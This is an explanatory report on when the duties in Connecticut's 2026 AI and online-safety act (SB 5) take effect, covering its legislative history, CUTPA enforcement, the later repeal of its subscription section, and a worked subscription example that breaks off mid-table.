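# When the duties of Connecticut's 2026 AI law (SB 5) begin, from October 2026 to January 2028

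## What the act is and how its dates work

Connecticut Public Act 26-15 is a 2026 state law on artificial intelligence (AI) and minors' use of social media. It started as Senate Bill 5, and many people still call it SB 5. Officials and lawyers also call it the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, or CART Act. The text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), has 39 sections over 74 pages. If a law firm's or newspaper's summary gives a different date, the date in the act is the correct one.

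The act is more like a collection of separate laws than a single scheme. Sixteen sections deal with businesses and employers, including companies that sell AI subscriptions, companies that train the largest AI models, and operators of AI companions, which are chatbots that converse in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. These sections also cover software that helps employers decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, programs that generate images, sound or video, and layoffs connected with AI. The last and longest of the sixteen restricts what social media platforms may show to minors. The other 23 sections concern state agencies, schools and colleges. Among other things, the state must open an online AI academy, study the effect of AI on jobs, list the AI systems its agencies use, and plan a "sandbox" in which companies could test products under lighter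 rules.

### Passage and approval

The Senate passed the bill on April 21, 2026, after replacing the committee's text with an amendment, and the House agreed to the amended bill on May 1. The votes were 32 to 4 in the Senate and 131 to 17 in the House, according to International Business Times UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026). The bill reached Governor Ned Lamont on May 14. He approved it on May 27, according to both the Connecticut General Assembly's bill history and the last page of the act.

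Some sources give other signing dates. Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, gives June 2. A signing ceremony that day explains the date. Connecticut Senate Democrats, in *AI Bill Signing Ceremony* (2026), invited the press to watch the governor sign at the Hartford Applied AI Center at 10 a.m., and WSHU's *CT passes new AI law adding regulations on chatbots, social media* (2026) confirms that lawmakers and officials gathered in Hartford for the ceremony. On the same day, the Office of Governor Ned Lamont announced in *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) that he "has signed" the act, wording consistent with an earlier signature. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, give a third date, May 29. The bill history has no entry for that day, and no known event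 accounts for it.

The date the governor signed the bill affects only five sections, none of which regulates a business. They took effect "from passage", which in Connecticut usage means the day the bill became law, here with the governor's approval. Every other section has a calendar date printed at its head, and that date would be the same whether he signed in May or June.

### Three kinds of date

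A reader who looks only at the date at the head of a section will sometimes get the wrong answer, because the schedule mixes three kinds of date:

- An *effective date* is the day on which a section becomes law. Section 15, on marking AI-generated media, took effect on October 1, 2026.
- An *application date* is a later day, written inside a section already in effect, from which the section covers conduct. Section 10, on written notices to workers and job applicants, has been law since October 1, 2026, but it covers only employers who deploy the relevant software on or after October 1, 2027.
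- A *deadline* is the day by which a person or agency must have completed a task. The largest AI developers have until January 1, 2027 to set up a channel for anonymous reports from their safety staff, under a section that took effect three months earlier.

Application dates are the easiest to miss. An employer who checks only the heading of section 10 would conclude that the duty to notify applicants began in October 2026, a year too early. Marmor and colleagues write that the law takes effect in stages from October 1, 2026, but that the employment duties apply to systems deployed on or after October 1, 2027.

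December 31, 2027 belongs to none of the three kinds of date. For violations of the employment-software rules on or before that day, the Attorney General may give a business 60 days, called the cure period, to fix the violation before suing. The cut-off applies to the day of the violation, so a business that breaks a rule in the last week of December 2027 could still be curing it in February 2028. The Attorney General can choose not to offer a cure period, and may offer one only after determining that a cure is possible.

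### Why October 1 and July 1 keep appearing

Each of the act's 39 sections specifies its own effective date, so Connecticut's default date doesn't apply to any of them. Under General Statutes section 2-32, reproduced in FindLaw's *Effective date of public and special acts*, public acts take effect on the first day of October after the session that passed them, unless they specify otherwise. Fifteen of the sections specify October 1, 2026, the same date the default would have given them. Summaries of the act tend to start from the default rule. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, and the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) both give October 1, 2026 as the date for everything not otherwise specified, which works as shorthand.

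The state's fiscal year starts on July 1 (Section 32 refers to "the fiscal year ending June 30, 2027"). Eight sections took effect on July 1, 2026, and three more will take effect on July 1, 2027. All eleven concern public programs or education.

The act's 39 sections take effect between May 27, 2026 and January 1, 2028. Thirteen are in effect before October 2026, and 28 by October 1. Seven more follow on January 1, 2027, three on July 1, 2027, and the last, on social media, on January 1, 2028. *SB 5 in Five* (2026), an overview from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, gives the range as October 2026 to January 2028, which is correct for the duties on businesses but leaves out the thirteen earlier sections.

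### CUTPA and the Attorney General

Most of the duties on businesses have no penalty of their own. The legislature instead made them enforceable through the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA), a consumer-protection law from 1973. Its central provision, reproduced in Justia's *Section 42-110b* (2023), bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts or practices in trade or commerce. Under the 2026 act, a breach of one of these duties automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive practice. If a company sells an AI subscription without the required notice, for example, the Attorney General, the state's chief civil lawyer, has to prove that the notice was missing but not that leaving it out was unfair.

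Ordinarily, several parties can enforce CUTPA. Private suits are the most common use of the law, according to the Connecticut Department of Consumer Protection's *The Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA)*. Under Justia's *Section 42-110g* (2018), a person who loses money or property through a banned practice may sue for actual damages, and the court may add punitive damages. The same section covers class actions. The Commissioner of Consumer Protection can also enforce the law administratively. Under section 42-110d, in the Connecticut General Assembly's current text of CUTPA, the commissioner can subpoena records, hold a hearing, order a business to stop a banned practice, impose a civil penalty, and order restitution where the amount involved is below $10,000.

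Only the Attorney General can enforce most of the attached duties in the 2026 act. This applies to the duties on AI subscriptions (section 1), the general rules on AI companions (section 5), and the duties on employment software (section 12) and marking AI-generated media (section 15). Each section's enforcement clause also provides that section 42-110g does not apply and that nothing in the section creates a private right to sue. So a job applicant whom an employer failed to notify can complain to the Attorney General but cannot sue over the missing notice.

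The exclusion probably matters most for subscriptions, where each customer might lose a few dollars a month and a class action would be the natural remedy. Someone who was never told that a chatbot was a machine would often have had trouble suing under CUTPA anyway, because section 42-110g requires a loss of money or property. Claims on other legal grounds remain available. A rejected applicant can still bring a discrimination complaint, and under section 13 the employer cannot use its software as a defense. Section 33 includes a rule of evidence for private suits over injuries and property damage caused by AI models, so the legislature evidently expected such suits to continue.

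In a CUTPA case, the Attorney General can seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $5,000 for willful violations. A business that disobeys the injunction faces a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation (Justia, *Section 42-110o*, 2023).

Several sections depart from the pattern:

- Section 2 protects employees of frontier developers, which are companies doing business in Connecticut that train, or intend to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It doesn't use CUTPA. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1,000 per violation and for an injunction.
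- Section 6, on minors who use AI companions, reserves enforcement to the Attorney General but lacks the other two parts of the usual clause. "Solely by the Attorney General" is probably enough to keep private plaintiffs out. A plaintiff could reply that the legislature used the fuller wording in section 5 and left it out one section later.
- Section 39, on social media, has none of the three limits. A violation is an unfair or deceptive practice and CUTPA's ordinary machinery applies, private suits included, although users of a free platform would still have to show a loss of money or property.
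- Section 26, on layoff notices, has no enforcement clause at all.

For the duties that only the Attorney General can enforce, the scheduled date is the first day the office may act. How soon enforcement affects a business depends on the office's staff and priorities. Section 35 requires the Attorney General to appoint a technology fellow to help the office learn about AI, cybersecurity and data privacy, but only "within available appropriations".

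### The schedule in date order

Some sections have more than one date. Section 2 has an effective date and a deadline, and the employment-software rules have an effective date, an application date and a cure period. The "developer" of that software is the business that makes or substantially modifies it, and the "deployer" is the business that puts it into use. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the last calendar year. Provenance data are data in a file or its metadata that help verify the file's authenticity, origin or modification history. A WARN notice is the written notice that federal law requires employers to give before plant closings and mass layoffs.

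These dates come from the act as the governor approved it. In its list of the session's major acts, the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026) cites the act under AI, together with sections 46, 47 and 67 of a second bill, House Bill 5222, which the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (2026) lists as Public Act 26-100. Anyone relying on a date should read those sections too.

| Date | Section | Whom it binds | Duty | Kind of date |
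|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 27, 2026 (passage) | 16, 32 | Nobody at first: legislative leaders and the Comptroller gain options | Leaders may ask for a science adviser on AI; the Comptroller may help steer a health AI competition | Effective date |
| May 27, 2026 (passage) | 28, 29, 35 | Economic development commissioner; a University of Connecticut policy institute; Attorney General | Add technology to the state's economic plan; study AI and jobs; run a technology fellowship | Effective date |
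| July 1, 2026 | 17, 18, 31 | Board of Regents for Higher Education; legislative working group; Office of Higher Education | Create the AI academy; recommend AI policy; coordinate AI research | Effective date |
| July 1, 2026 | 23–25 | Department of Education; technology talent committee | Apply new rules on workforce funds and programs | Effective date |
| July 1, 2026 | 27, 34 | Teacher-training programs; public schools | Teach computer science, including AI in public schools | Effective date |
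| July 31 and August 31, 2026 | 18 | Appointing officials; working group's chairs | Name the first members; hold the first meeting | Deadlines |
| October 1, 2026 | 1 | Sellers of AI subscriptions | Disclose key terms and obtain written acceptance | Effective date |
| October 1, 2026 | 2 | Frontier developers | Adopt no policy that allows retaliation against whistleblowers; give notice of rights | Effective date |
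| October 1, 2026 | 7–12 | Developers and deployers of employment software | None yet: the rules become law but cover later deployments | Effective date |
| October 1, 2026 | 13, 14 | Employers | Answer discrimination complaints without using the software as a defense | Effective date |
| October 1, 2026 | 15 | Makers of public image, audio or video generators with over one million monthly users | Include provenance data where reasonable | Effective date |
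| October 1, 2026 | 26 | Employers that file a WARN notice | Disclose whether the layoffs relate to AI or other technological change | Effective date |
| October 1, 2026 | 30, 37, 38 | Treasurer; Department of Administrative Services; state agencies | Publicize the academy; expand the AI inventory; follow state standards on AI | Effective date |
| December 31, 2026 | 17, 37 | Board of Regents; Department of Administrative Services | Establish the academy; complete the expanded inventory | Deadline |
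| January 1, 2027 | 2 | Large frontier developers | Have an anonymous reporting process | Deadline |
| January 1, 2027 | 4–6 | Operators of AI companions | Follow a safety protocol; disclose that the companion is not human; protect minors | Effective date |
| January 1, 2027 | 19–22 | Four state offices | Tell residents and small businesses about the academy | Effective date |
| January 1, 2027 | 16, 29 | Science advisers; university policy institute | Report to the legislature | Deadline |
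| February 1, 2027 | 18 | Working group | Report to the legislature | Deadline |
| July 1, 2027 | 3, 33, 36 | Economic development commissioner; Department of Consumer Protection; Chief Data Officer | Plan the sandbox; test outside verification of AI models; find state data useful for AI | Effective date |
| July 1, 2027 | 24 | Technology talent committee | Partner with colleges on AI training | Deadline |
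| October 1, 2027 | 8–10 | Developers and deployers of employment software | Give deployers the information they need; notify workers and applicants | Application date |
| December 31, 2027 | 12 | Developers and deployers of employment software | None: last day of violations for which the Attorney General may offer 60 days to cure | End of cure period |
| January 1, 2028 | 39 | Social media platforms | Limit personalized feeds and notifications for minors; show warnings | Effective date |
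| January 1, 2028 | 3, 36 | Economic development commissioner; Chief Data Officer | Recommend sandbox legislation; complete the data review | Deadline |
| March 1, 2028 | 39 | Social media platforms | Publish the first annual figures on users and settings | Deadline |

Four later dates, from December 31, 2028 to June 30, 2030, concern only the evaluation and the end of state pilot programs.

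## How and why the legislature set different start dates

SB 5 followed two failed attempts to pass a broad AI law in Connecticut. Senator James Maroney, the Senate chair of the General Law Committee, sponsored bills in 2024 and 2025, both numbered Senate Bill 2. The Senate passed both, but the House never voted on either, and Governor Lamont had threatened to veto the 2024 bill. Supporters of SB 5 therefore needed a bill that the House and the governor would accept, and the final text probably reflects that.

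The General Law Committee held its hearing on March 4, 2026 and approved a rewritten bill on March 16. This committee version reached the Senate on April 2, and Senate Amendment A replaced it on April 21. The Connecticut General Assembly's printed copy of the amendment ends with a table of effective dates for 39 sections, all of which match the dates now in the act. The House changed none of them. The final schedule therefore existed by the time of the Senate vote, and the committee version shows the schedule as it stood a few weeks earlier.

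### How the dates changed

The committee version, which the Connecticut General Assembly published as File 338, had 37 sections. Seven would have started on passage, seven on July 1, 2026, fifteen on October 1, 2026, seven on January 1, 2027 and one on July 1, 2027. The act also has fifteen sections that start on October 1, 2026 and seven that start on January 1, 2027, even though the amendment removed several sections and added new ones with the same start dates.

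| Subject | Committee version | Senate Amendment A and the act |
|---|---|---|
| AI subscriptions | October 1, 2026 | Same |
| Frontier developers: no policies that allow retaliation | October 1, 2026 | Same |
| Large frontier developers: anonymous reporting channel | January 1, 2027 | Same |
| Large frontier developers: first quarterly report to directors | May 1, 2027 | No fixed first date; at least quarterly |
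| AI companions | January 1, 2027 | Same |
| Employment software: main notices | October 1, 2027 | Same |
| Employment software: notice under anti-discrimination law | October 1, 2026 | Removed |
| Employment software: cure period | No end date | Violations up to December 31, 2027 |
| Marking AI-generated content | October 1, 2027 | October 1, 2026, with a narrower duty |
| Layoff notices | October 1, 2026 | Same |
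| Social media and minors | None | January 1, 2028 |
| Limits on state agencies' use of AI | None | October 1, 2026 |
| Limits on AI during state union contracts | October 1, 2026 | Removed |
| Safe harbor for businesses that use AI | October 1, 2026 | Replaced by a verification pilot, July 1, 2027 |
| Research on AI and jobs | Labor Department hub by July 1, 2026 | University study due January 1, 2027 |
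| AI cooperation program | On passage; running by January 1, 2027 | July 1, 2026; no deadline |
| Sandbox plan | July 1, 2027; recommendations by January 1, 2028 | Same |

Most duties on businesses kept their start dates, even where the amendment changed the duties themselves. For example, the committee version of the rules on AI companions had penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and up to $25,000 for each violation of the rules on minors, and it let families sue over violations involving minors. The amendment removed these penalties and the right to sue, and added a long list of exceptions to the definition of a companion, but kept the start date of January 1, 2027.

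The start date for AI subscriptions also stayed at October 1, 2026. The committee version required the Commissioner of Consumer Protection to prescribe the form of the notice and adopt regulations. Sellers could hardly have complied on October 1 if the commissioner hadn't yet published the form. The amendment dropped both requirements, so the duty could start without any action by the department.

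Among the sections that remained recognizable, the effective date changed only for the AI cooperation program. The changes to dates within sections were more important.

The duty to mark AI-generated content began a year earlier under the act than it would have under the committee version. The committee's section 15 would have taken effect on October 1, 2026 but covered developers only from October 1, 2027. It would have applied to businesses of any size in the state that made a system able to generate synthetic content, and consumers had to be able to detect the mark. Text-only content was exempt. Section 15 of the act has applied since October 1, 2026 and requires less. It covers only generators of images, sound or video with more than one million users a month, and they have to include provenance data only as far as is commercially and technically reasonable. The committee's section had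 no enforcement clause, but the Attorney General can enforce the act's section through CUTPA.

It seems fair to describe the result as a smaller duty with an earlier start, because the old and new duties both occupy section 15 and are meant to let people recognize AI-generated media. But whether this was a change of date is debatable. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5 (File 338, as amended by Senate "A")* (2026) lists the old section among the provisions that the amendment removed and "embedded metadata" among those it added, which suggests that the legislature dropped one duty and created another.

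The employment notices kept their start date of October 1, 2027, but the committee version also contained a second notice duty that would have started earlier. Section 14 would have amended the state's anti-discrimination law to make it a discriminatory practice for an employer to fail to give a worker or applicant advance written notice that it would use decision software. The notice would have had to include the software's trade name and the types and sources of personal information it would analyze. This duty had no application date, so it would have bound employers from October 1, 2026, a year before the other notices. The fiscal note attached to the committee version is consistent with this reading. It projected small costs from section 14 for the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, the state's civil rights agency, starting in the fiscal year beginning in July 2026.

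Senate Amendment A deleted this second duty and moved the trade name and the data details into the notice due from October 2027. This gave employers an extra year, although the date in section 10 never changed. The committee version would have let a person complain to the Commission about a missing notice, but the amendment left only the Attorney General able to act on one.

The bill as first drafted had no cure period, according to the New England Connectivity and Telecommunications Association (NECTA), a trade group that asked for one at the hearing. The committee version added the option of a 60-day cure period, with no end date. Senate Amendment A limited the option to violations on or before December 31, 2027. Because the notices are not due until October 1, 2027, the option now covers about three months of violations.

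### What the legislature said about its reasons

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) summarizes the hearing and gives reasons for the committee version, topic by topic. For example, whistleblower protection should let employees report dangers without fear of retaliation, and the rules on AI companions respond to incidents in which chatbots encouraged self-harm. None of these reasons explains a date. The report also states that it does not represent the intent of the General Assembly or either chamber, so it is good evidence of what witnesses asked for but weak evidence of why legislators chose anything. An explanation from the bill's managers during the debates of April 21 or May 1 would be stronger evidence of legislators' reasons.

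Several witnesses raised timing. The Labor Department asked for a later date for one program and for talks about the date of another. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA), the state's main business lobby, asked for longer implementation timelines. NECTA asked for the cure period. The requests and the later changes to the text are on record, but any link between them is inferred, because a change that matches a request could have had another cause.

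The witnesses were also responding to an earlier draft than the committee version. That draft had different section numbers and included an AI policy office and a "learning laboratory" program that the committee later removed. The effective date a witness criticized in March may therefore differ from the one that appeared in April.

### Agencies without money or staff

The best-documented explanation concerns state agencies. Labor Commissioner Dante Bartolomeo told the committee that her department lacked the resources for an Artificial Intelligence Workforce Research Hub, which would track the effect of AI on jobs, and asked for a later effective date. The committee version still required the hub by July 1, 2026, "within existing appropriations", with a first report by October 1. The legislature's fiscal analysts thought the department would need to hire an economist and a research assistant,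 which would cost about $308,500 in the first year, including benefits.

Senate Amendment A then replaced the hub with a one-time study of the same subject by the Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy at the University of Connecticut, with a report due on January 1, 2027. The Labor Department, which would have run the hub, had asked for more time. That request, the cost estimate and the deletion of the hub are probably related, but no document in the committee's record connects them.

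The Department of Consumer Protection also said the bill would give it new responsibilities that the governor's budget did not fund. The Department of Economic and Community Development and the Office of Workforce Strategy raised similar concerns about their own programs. The General Assembly's fiscal note on the committee version put the total cost to agencies at about $4.3 million in the fiscal year ending June 2027 and $4.1 million in the next.

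The amendment removed or changed several of the most expensive items:

- The Office of Health Strategy would have had to start a program using AI to improve residents' health by July 1, 2026, at an estimated $2 million a year. In the act, the Comptroller may help steer a health competition but doesn't have to.
- The Department of Consumer Protection would have had to run a safe harbor program, under which businesses that followed approved guidelines would have had some protection from enforcement. Analysts expected it to need a consultant for about $500,000, as well as some of the time of four new employees. The act has a pilot program on independent verification instead, which starts nine months later, on July 1, 2027, and only "within available appropriations".
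- The AI cooperation program would have cost the Department of Economic and Community Development up to $398,200 a year. The amendment gave it to the Office of Higher Education, again without new money, and moved its start from passage to July 1, 2026, the first day of a fiscal year.

Cost explains the changes to public programs well, but not all of their dates. Both versions put off the plan for a regulatory sandbox until July 1, 2027, although the analysts expected the department to write it with its existing staff. The amendment also removed a technology advisory board that the analysts thought would cost nothing.

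Shortages of state staff and money mostly do not explain the start dates for the duties on businesses. The analysts estimated that the Attorney General's office would need seven more employees to enforce the committee version's rules on AI companions and employment software. If a staff shortage had determined when enforcement began, the amendment should have given the office less to do in 2026. Instead, it gave the office more by moving the lead on subscriptions and frontier developers there from the Department of Consumer Protection and adding the provenance duty, with all three starting on October 1, 2026. A lack of public money also does not explain why employers have until October 2027 and social media platforms until January 2028, since those businesses bear most of the cost of complying.

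### Time for businesses to prepare

Businesses also need time to prepare, and much of the schedule seems to allow more time for duties that are harder to meet. After the governor approved the law on May 27, 2026, sellers of AI subscriptions had about four months to write a notice and obtain acceptances. Operators of AI companions have seven months from the approval to build a system for detecting signs of suicide risk. Employers have sixteen months. They depend on the developers of their software for information about what it does with personal data, so both employers and developers have to be ready. Social media platforms have nineteen months to find ways to estimate users' ages, obtain parents' consent and change default settings.

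Section 2 follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Starting October 1, 2026, a frontier developer may not adopt policies that allow retaliation. Complying mainly means reviewing contracts and handbooks. The largest developers have three more months to set up an anonymous channel, which takes more work.

All of this is inference. CBIA's request for longer timelines shows that businesses wanted more time, but the committee didn't say in its statement of reasons that anyone had measured how much time each duty required. The dates also stayed the same when the duties changed. Under the committee version, an operator of an AI companion had to make "reasonable efforts" to detect expressions of suicide risk. The act requires evidence-based methods, a second kind of referral if the user expresses the risk again, and publication of the protocol on the operator's website. Other duties on those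 operators became lighter. For example, operators must remind adults every three hours, instead of every hour, that they are talking to a machine. The changes may have roughly canceled out, but it seems more likely that nobody reconsidered the date.

The start date for provenance data is the hardest to explain by preparation time. Embedding the data in every generated image and making it hard to remove is an engineering task, and the amendment cut the time for it from sixteen months to four. The narrower scope helps to explain the cut, since a company whose generator has more than a million users a month usually has the resources for the work. The qualification "commercially and technically reasonable" also protects a company that can't yet do all of it. Even so, if the legislature had been concerned only with preparation time, it would have had little reason to remove the extra year.

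The start dates don't follow the order of urgency either. Senate Democrats testified that protections against harmful chatbots were urgently needed, citing minors whom AI companions had encouraged to attempt suicide. Those protections start three months after the rules on subscription notices. A supporter could reply with the argument about preparation time again, since a company can rewrite a notice faster than it can make a chatbot safer.

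### October 1, July 1 and existing calendars

October 1 is the default start date, and drafters may write it into a section out of habit. That would explain why fifteen sections in each version start on October 1, 2026. This is hard to test, because a deliberate choice of October 1 would look the same in print.

Legislators may also have chosen October 1, 2027 out of habit. The committee version delayed only two business duties within their sections, the employment notices and the marking of AI content, and it started both on that date, one year after the default. A one-year grace period is easy to agree on and doesn't require working out how long compliance takes. The amendment kept the grace period for employers but removed it for marking, so someone did consider the two duties separately at that point.

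Other dates came from older statutes. Section 27 amends a law on teacher training, changing its starting date from July 1, 2020 to July 1, 2026. Section 37 moves the deadline for the state's inventory of AI systems from December 31, 2023 to December 31, 2026. The text of both sections shows the deleted years in brackets. Section 28 adds AI and other technologies to a strategic plan that the commissioner of economic development must prepare every four years, counting from July 2015. The next plan is due by July 2027, which may be why section 28 took effect on passage, though this is a guess.

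The reporting deadlines follow the legislature's calendar. Regular sessions open in January in odd years and in February in even years. The science advisers and the university institute report by January 1, 2027, and the working group on AI policy by February 1. Recommendations on the sandbox are due on January 1, 2028, shortly before that year's session. Legislators would want the reports while they can still act on them, although the committee didn't mention this in its statement of reasons.

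Some of the act's start dates depend on the deadline for the online AI academy. The academy is due by December 31, 2026, and the Labor Department and three other state offices must begin telling people about it the next day. Bartolomeo had asked for further discussion of the Labor Department's date, because adding the information to the unemployment benefits website would take resources. The analysts estimated that the change would cost only $1,000. The Treasurer's duty under section 30 began on October 1, 2026, three months before the academy has to exist. That section requires the Treasurer to make efforts to ensure that certain families know about the academy. Senate Amendment A added the section, and its drafters may have used the usual date without checking it against the others.

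The end date of the cure period has a precedent in Connecticut's 2022 data privacy law. That law also gave businesses 60 days to correct violations, and the obligation to offer this time ended on December 31, 2024, eighteen months after the law began to apply. This precedent doesn't explain why the cure period in the 2026 act is so much shorter in practice. The drafters may have counted from October 1, 2026, when the employment sections became law, which would make the period fifteen months.

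None of these habits explains why the AI companion duties begin on January 1, 2027, or why the social media duties begin on January 1, 2028. Both are round dates at the start of a year, but that doesn't explain the choice of year.

### Separate bills with their own dates

The act combines material that legislators also put forward elsewhere, most clearly in Senate Bill 435, which the Labor and Public Employees Committee approved 9 to 4 on March 19, 2026. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 435* (2026) gives a single effective date for the whole bill, October 1, 2026. The bill would have gone much further than SB 5. Employers that used software to help make employment decisions would have needed a human to review each of those decisions and an independent auditor to check the software for bias each year, and workers could have sued.

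Three smaller parts of the labor bill, SB 435, closely resemble parts of the act: the expanded inventory of state AI systems, the limits on agencies' use of AI, and the question to employers about whether layoffs are connected with AI. Both the bill and the act set October 1, 2026 as the start date for all three. The layoff question was already in the committee version of SB 5, and Senate Amendment A added the other two. It is reasonable to infer that the drafters took them from the labor bill and made them less strict. For example, SB 435 would have required an agency to have specific legal authority to buy an AI system, while the act requires it to follow standards set by two state departments.

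The shared date proves little, since October 1 is also the default. A better test is the requirement for notices about employment software, which would have begun in October 2026 under SB 435 and in October 2027 under SB 5. The committee version of SB 5 contained both dates, because its extra notice duty under anti-discrimination law closely resembled one in SB 435. It is unclear which committee borrowed from the other, as both published their texts on April 2. The Senate chose the later date, October 2027.

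The social media section may also have come from separate work on the subject. The committee version of the bill did not cover social media, though it was already titled "An Act Concerning Online Safety". The section first appeared in Senate Amendment A, already complete, with its own definitions and the latest effective date in the act.

A reporting deadline supports the same conclusion. By March 1, 2028, each platform must publish figures for "the preceding calendar year", including the share of users for whom it had a parent's consent and the share with the protective default settings. But none of these requirements will have been in force in 2027. The deadline would make sense if an earlier draft had started the section on January 1, 2027, and someone had postponed the effective date by a year without changing the reporting date. It could also be an ordinary mistake. If the effective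 date was postponed, combining bills doesn't explain why.

### Other states' dates

Representative Nick Menapace told the committee that SB 5 was consistent with approaches in neighboring states, naming New York and Vermont. The act also directs the commissioner who plans the sandbox to contact similar programs elsewhere, and the working group to review other states' AI laws. His statement and these provisions show an interest in common rules but don't mention common start dates.

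The committee's section on marking closely followed the European Union's AI Act, down to the requirement that technical solutions be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". The amendment instead used California's AI Transparency Act as its model, which applies to anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system with more than a million monthly users. In the spring of 2026, California's law was due to start that August 2. A company large enough to be covered by Connecticut's new section 15 was therefore probably already preparing to comply with California's law, and an October start would have added little work. No one is on record making this argument, but it is the best explanation for why this one major duty was given an earlier start date.

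A similar argument applies to frontier developers. Since January 1, 2026, California has protected their safety staff from retaliation and required the largest companies to have an anonymous reporting channel. To meet Connecticut's deadlines of October 2026 and January 2027, those companies have to extend measures they should already have.

The start dates for other parts of the law don't closely match those in other states. New York's rules on AI companions began in November 2025 and California's in January 2026, so Connecticut's operators had a longer wait even though the largest already faced similar duties. In employment, Illinois has required notice of AI use since January 1, 2026, and Colorado's broader law was due to begin on June 30, 2026, until the state replaced it. Connecticut would not have chosen October 2027 if it had wanted to keep pace with either. Following other states seems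 to have made short deadlines possible in some cases without determining the dates.

### Bargaining with businesses and the governor

After two failed bills, the sponsors may have traded later dates for support. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's summary of the hearing, Chris Davis of the business group CBIA supported the training programs but called the regulatory parts duplicative and burdensome. He asked the committee to narrow the definitions, extend the timelines and exempt small businesses. The Connecticut Restaurant and Hospitality Association shared his concerns about small firms. The American Staffing Association objected to a rule requiring employers to explain adverse decisions after making them.

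Business groups got much of what they wanted by April 21. The amendment removed the requirement to explain adverse decisions. It also narrowed the definition of employment software. The definition had covered software whose output was more than a trivial factor in a decision, and now the output must be a "substantial factor". The amendment deleted the early notice duty under anti-discrimination law, which in effect gave CBIA the longer timeline it wanted. Unions had asked for workers to have a right to sue over the software, but the act doesn't include one.

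If this was a bargain, most of it concerned what businesses have to do and who can sue them. The main date for employers stayed at October 1, 2027, and small businesses got no exemption from the notices. The amendment also set an end date for the cure period, which businesses could otherwise have relied on indefinitely, and gave large companies that make image and video generators an earlier start date. Business lobbying for delays could explain the deleted notice duty and perhaps the nineteen months for social media platforms, but not these other changes.

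The governor's influence is harder to judge. His 2024 veto threat gave the sponsors a reason to consult him before the Senate voted. When he signed the act, his office presented it as an online safety measure for young people, which suggests that he valued the social media section and the rules on companions. That might help explain why the amendment added social media. It doesn't explain why the section starts so late, since a governor who wanted credit for protecting children would presumably have preferred an earlier start. The late date could have been a concession to get platforms or hesitant legislators to accept the section, or it could reflect the risk of lawsuits, which have delayed similar laws in other states. There is less evidence to explain January 1, 2028 than any other date in the act.

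## Duties on businesses that began on October 1, 2026

Businesses in Connecticut took on duties on October 1, 2026 concerning AI subscriptions, whistleblowers at frontier developers, AI-generated media, discrimination complaints and layoffs. The subscription duty no longer comes from the act, because the legislature repealed section 1 before it took effect.

The repeal is in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a consumer-protection law that started as House Bill 5222. Governor Lamont signed it on June 2, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). Section 67 immediately repealed sections 1 and 33 of the AI act, which Lamont had approved on May 27, so section 1, on subscriptions, lasted six days and never bound a seller. Section 46 of the new law replaced section 1 and kept its start date of October 1, 2026, but has a much shorter list of companies that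 must comply. Section 47 replaced section 33, the pilot program on independent verification of AI models, and moved its start from July 1 to October 1, 2027.

### AI subscriptions

Section 1 would have applied to anyone doing business in Connecticut who sold a subscription to a product that "uses or incorporates" any form of AI. That could have included a music service with automatic recommendations or a home camera that recognizes faces. Under section 46, a seller must comply only if it meets all of these conditions:

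- It does business in Connecticut and creates, codes or otherwise produces a generative AI system.
- The system has more than one million users a month.
- Consumers can use the system for personal purposes.
- The seller offers the system to Connecticut consumers in exchange for a fee or other compensation.

The new section also defines "consumer" more narrowly. Subscription Insider's *Connecticut Requires Written Acceptance for Certain AI Subscription Renewals* (2026) explains that the definition excludes people who use the service for work or on behalf of a business, nonprofit or government body. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) calls the old and new provisions "substantially similar", which is true of what the notice must contain but not of who must send it.

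Some summaries still reflect the repealed text. Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation part 3* uses section 1's broad term, "AI technology", and PYMNTS's *Connecticut Requires AI Companies to Disclose Subscription Limits* attributes the requirements to SB 5. A small software company that relied on the old wording could wrongly conclude that it had to comply.

It is unclear whether the new definition of a generative AI system covers assistants that produce only text. The definition covers technology that uses machine learning "to generate images, audio or video", and adds that this includes systems using natural language processing. A text-only assistant arguably falls outside it, because the addition seems to describe techniques rather than another kind of output. But section 46 also requires sellers to disclose limits on tokens, the units in which language models process text, and on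 transcription, whose output is text. A company with a popular text-only assistant would therefore be taking a risk if it ignored the law.

#### What the notice must contain

A seller may not start a subscription or collect a fee until it has given the consumer a written notice of the key terms and the consumer has then accepted them in writing. The notice must contain enough information for a reasonable person to decide whether to buy. It must disclose any limits the seller may impose, such as a monthly cap on images or a restriction based on the consumer's own conduct, and whether the seller has discretion to remove features or reduce their quantity or quality.

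At renewal, the notice must state any new or changed limits for the coming term, and any new or changed discretion to cut the service. Section 46 doesn't prescribe a screen, button or wording for the acceptance. Ticking a box beside a written statement is probably enough. The consumer has to provide the acceptance, so silence is not enough.

The rule does not restrict the limits themselves. A seller can reserve a broad power to reduce the service at any time, as long as it discloses that power and the customer accepts it. This may encourage sellers to reserve as much power as they can at the start, so that they have less new discretion to disclose later.

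#### A monthly plan that renews on October 14, 2026

Suppose a Hartford resident pays $20 a month for an image generator with three million users. She signed up in June, and her plan renews on the 14th of each month. Her October 14 renewal is the first that section 46 covers, since the September 14 renewal came before the law took effect. The ban applies to renewing a subscription and to collecting a renewal fee, regardless of when the customer joined.

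| Position on October 14 | What the notice must cover | Is a new acceptance necessary? |
|---|---|---|
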